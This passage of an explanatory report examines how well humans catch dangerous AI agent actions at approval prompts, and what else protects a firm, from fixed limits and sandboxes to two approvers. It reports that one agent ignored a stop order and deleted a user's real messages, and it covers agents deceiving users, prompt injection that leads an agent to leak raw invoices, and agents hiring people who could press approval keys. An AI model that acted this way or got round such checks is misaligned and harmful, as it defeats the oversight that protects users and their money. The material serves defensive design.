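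In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command. The testers were not told what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which the testers refused 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore matters, but even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so a director guarding the company's money may well do better. Anthropic was also using the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check.

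A more widely repeated figure is that people miss a third of risky commands. It comes from scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a developer's analysis of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats. The developer describes it as a game, not an academic study, and points out that about 34% of the commands were threats, far more than anyone meets at work. The players also knew that threats were coming, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single one without warning. That probably explains much of the gap between missing a third and missing 86%. The game's figure is better evidence of how well people catch threats when they are alert and looking for them than of how well they do during ordinary office work.

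About 35% of the game's players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that went beyond the task, for example by reading stored login credentials. The command they missed most often, 65% of the time, had a harmless name but ran a script that sent data to an outside server. Players could see the script's contents in the log just above the prompt.

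Sometimes the pending action gives no clue that it is unsafe. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable. In an experiment with 80 volunteers, people who saw a short description of each action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. When the researchers organised the same facts around the action's consequences, the rate was 24.2%, although this last improvement could be due to chance.

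The median decision took 33 seconds with the organised evidence, compared with 16 with the short description, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. But the finance director might need that evidence, because a trusted screen can display the correct payee and account number for the $500,000 transfer and still omit that the agent changed the supplier's bank details last week.

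| Study | Who decided | Harmful or unrequested actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testers who didn't know what the study measured | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Volunteers reviewing an agent's requests | 45% |
| scalex.dev | Players expecting threats | 66% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | Volunteers reviewing an agent's requests | 76% |

People do worse when the agent itself is deceiving them. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 8.6% of 303 people using compromised agents noticed the deception, and experts were more susceptible than others in some scenarios. Making an effort to check doesn't always help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident when they missed defects as they were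 on other tasks. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that a display drawn by trusted code helped automated approvers far more than a second device did, but it did not test people.

### Fewer prompts, fixed limits and delays

If people stop reading after the fiftieth prompt, a company can ask them less often. *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026), a software developer's guide, suggests sorting actions by how much harm a mistake would do. An agent could draft an email without asking, but would always need approval to move money or delete data. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of shopping agents, reports that a targeted check reduced unwarranted purchases with far fewer interruptions than confirming everything.

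People also seem to think harder about some questions than others. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. The 39% rate suggests that users read the plans, though they may reject them for bad engineering rather than danger. Even after a user approves a plan, the agent still chooses the steps.

Setting limits in advance should further reduce the number of decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the seven excessive actions. Another group first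 set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11.

The rules made protection worse, with the group that wrote them blocking about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions after statistical adjustment. The comparison is imperfect because Yan added some people to this group later instead of assigning them at random. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until the agent asked, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered.

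An automated check can take over some of the work of reviewing commands. Anthropic's software blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to its testers, or 89%. The testers blocked only six that the software would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943, an increase of less than one percentage point. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Even after improvements, the software missed 7% of deliberately difficult attacks in tests by the safety company Apollo Research.

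A compulsory delay gives the approver or someone else a second chance to notice a mistake. The director deceived by deepfakes in Singapore alerted the bank the next day, so a two-day hold might have kept the money from leaving. But the scammers' second demand exposed them, and with a hold in place they might have waited to make it. A supplier can usually wait two days for a $500,000 payment, but the same delay would be unworkable for urgent actions such as repairing a failed server.

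### Colleagues, thieves and hired hands

Touching a security key doesn't identify who touched it, so a colleague might press the director's key as a favour, a thief might take it from a drawer and press it, or an agent might pay somebody to press it. The formal proofs that certain devices can establish human approval assume that the agent can't physically touch anything, but an agent that hires people can have them touch the device for it.

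AI agents can already hire people for ordinary errands. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, advertises that agents can hire people for real-world tasks and claims more than 787,000 profiles. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. RentAHuman's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator describes live trials, including an AI-managed laundromat.

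It is harder to establish how often agents do the hiring. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings in February and found that 99 of them (32.7%) came through interfaces meant for software, though people can use those interfaces too. Four listings were for posing as another person at work, and one was for help with one-time login codes. Requesters had filled only a small percentage of the 12,049 places offered.

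*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks advertised at the end of May, nearly all on the same marketplace. Almost half required physical action. Accounts labelled as agents or bots had posted 72 of the tasks, using only 20 names. But the labels are unreliable. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including every one posted through a software interface. Neither study documents an agent hiring somebody to approve its own request. A hired stranger would also have to reach the director's device, which is much easier in a shared office than in a locked room.

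A fingerprint or face check at every approval stops most of these stand-ins. A PIN is weaker, because the director can tell it to a colleague and a thief can watch somebody type it. But with a biometric check, the company must enrol a deputy for when the director is ill or on holiday, and needs another way to approve urgent payments when the sensor rejects the right person. It may also have to give an outside provider images of its employees' faces. YeckehZaare makes a related point about hired workers, that proving you did something can expose you. Of the tasks advertised for these workers, 31% include a request for proof of identity. If only the director can pass the check, criminals also have a reason to find the director.

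### The approver as a target

Cryptocurrency owners already face this problem, because many can make large, irreversible transfers alone. The industry calls physical coercion of these owners a "wrench attack". CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* lists 72 cases in 2025, 75% more than in 2024, with kidnapping the main form. CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) counts 52 verified cases worldwide in the first half of 2026, with about $124.1 million in losses and ransom demands. The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026) reports 39 cases for the same period of 2025.

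The dollar figure includes ransom demands, so it is larger than what the attackers received. The number of attacks is probably too low. According to BeInCrypto's *Crypto Wrench Attacks Could Reach Record High in 2026, CertiK Projects* (2026), CertiK initially counted 28 cases for January to March. Its July report raised this to 35. The same article reports that French officials had confirmed 41 incidents since January, more than the 34 that CertiK had then verified worldwide for the first four months of the year. The Block's *Crypto 'wrench attacks' on the rise* (2026) says that many attacks probably go unreported and that victims' relatives are increasingly at risk. If kidnappers are holding a member of the director's family, the director may give in and pass a fingerprint check without freely approving the instruction.

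A company's finance director is a less attractive target than someone with a fortune in a hardware wallet, because a bank can sometimes freeze a transfer. The difference is smaller if one person's approval releases the money immediately.

One protection is a duress code, a second PIN that seems to work normally but silently raises an alarm or opens an account with little in it. Some hardware wallets let owners set up such a decoy account. A decoy works only if the attackers believe it, and those who know about decoys may demand the other PIN. Spending limits, delays and a second approver in another place work even when attackers know about them. A company can advertise these measures, which might deter an attack, but once an attack has begun, a delay could prolong a kidnapping.

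### Several people in one room

The best-known system that depends on several people being present protects the internet's naming system, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. ICANN, which coordinates the naming system, keeps a private key at the top of a chain of signatures. According to ICANN's *Inside the Room*, this root key signs a second key, which signs the data at the top level of the naming system. Devices around the world can then check that nobody has altered the addresses they receive. Someone who misused the root key could help send people to malicious sites without their noticing.

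ICANN normally brings out the root key four times a year, at a secure site in California or Virginia. Its staff meet there with Trusted Community Representatives, independent security experts from around the world. Each site has seven representatives who control the smartcards that activate the equipment, and at least three of them must take part. The key stays inside devices that never connect to a network and can destroy it if they detect tampering. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a representative describes watching the whole process in person and checking that everyone follows the procedure exactly.

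The public can also watch the ceremonies. *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), from IANA, the part of ICANN that runs them, includes a recording of the live broadcast from August 12, 2026, and the formal audit footage. The ceremony's purposes were to sign the second key for the last quarter of the year and to destroy two of the secure devices.

The pandemic exposed the weakness of requiring people to travel. In April 2020, several representatives sent ICANN's staff the physical keys to the boxes that held their smartcards and followed the ceremony by video. The small group at the site signed enough material for nine months instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again soon. The internet kept working, but for that ceremony the staff held keys that the representatives normally keep from them.

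Few companies could run a payment like a KSK ceremony. *KSK Ceremony 61* (Foley, 2025) announced the April 2026 ceremony's date 140 days ahead. A scaled-down ceremony would suit rare decisions, such as replacing the key that authorises all other approvals. For ordinary large payments, companies can require two people to approve separately.

Requiring two approvers is a strong defence against a thief, a dishonest director or a kidnapper, who would each need a second person's cooperation. It helps less against inattention. If each approver independently accepted 24.2% of unsafe requests, the lowest rate that Hossain and colleagues measured, both would accept about 6%. At the 55.0% rate measured with the short description, both would accept about 30%. Real approvers are rarely independent, as the Bybit theft showed, and the second may trust the first to have read the details. The requirement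 works better if the two people use different devices and check different records, for example with one comparing the account number with the supplier's contract.

### Restricting the agent instead

Some researchers and engineers would rather limit what an agent can do than rely on anyone's approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. People may turn off prompts that annoy them, and automatic approval is common. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

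The usual alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that every current commercial method for reducing approval prompts either gives the agent more freedom or depends on a correctly configured sandbox.

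Something other than the agent has to enforce a restriction. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and ignored her when she told it to stop. Holloran recommends putting the limits in ordinary program code, because persuasion can't change what the code does, and argues that if every tool seems to need approval, the agent probably has too much access.

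Automatic limits also make mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitoring software to block suspicious actions outright, one agent still caused an unsafe effect in 5.0% of tests, down from 43.3%. In Yan's tests, software that sorted an agent's tools into categories failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. These error rates are well below the rates at which people approved unsafe requests in most of the experiments. Developers also seem to want such limits. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

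The company in the example could restrict the agent so that it can't pay more than $10,000 or pay a new supplier, even with the director's approval. The agent's $500,000 transfer would then fail, however misleading the prompt. But somebody must be able to raise the limit or add a supplier, and the agent could ask for that change instead. The service would need the same evidence of approval for the change as for the payment.
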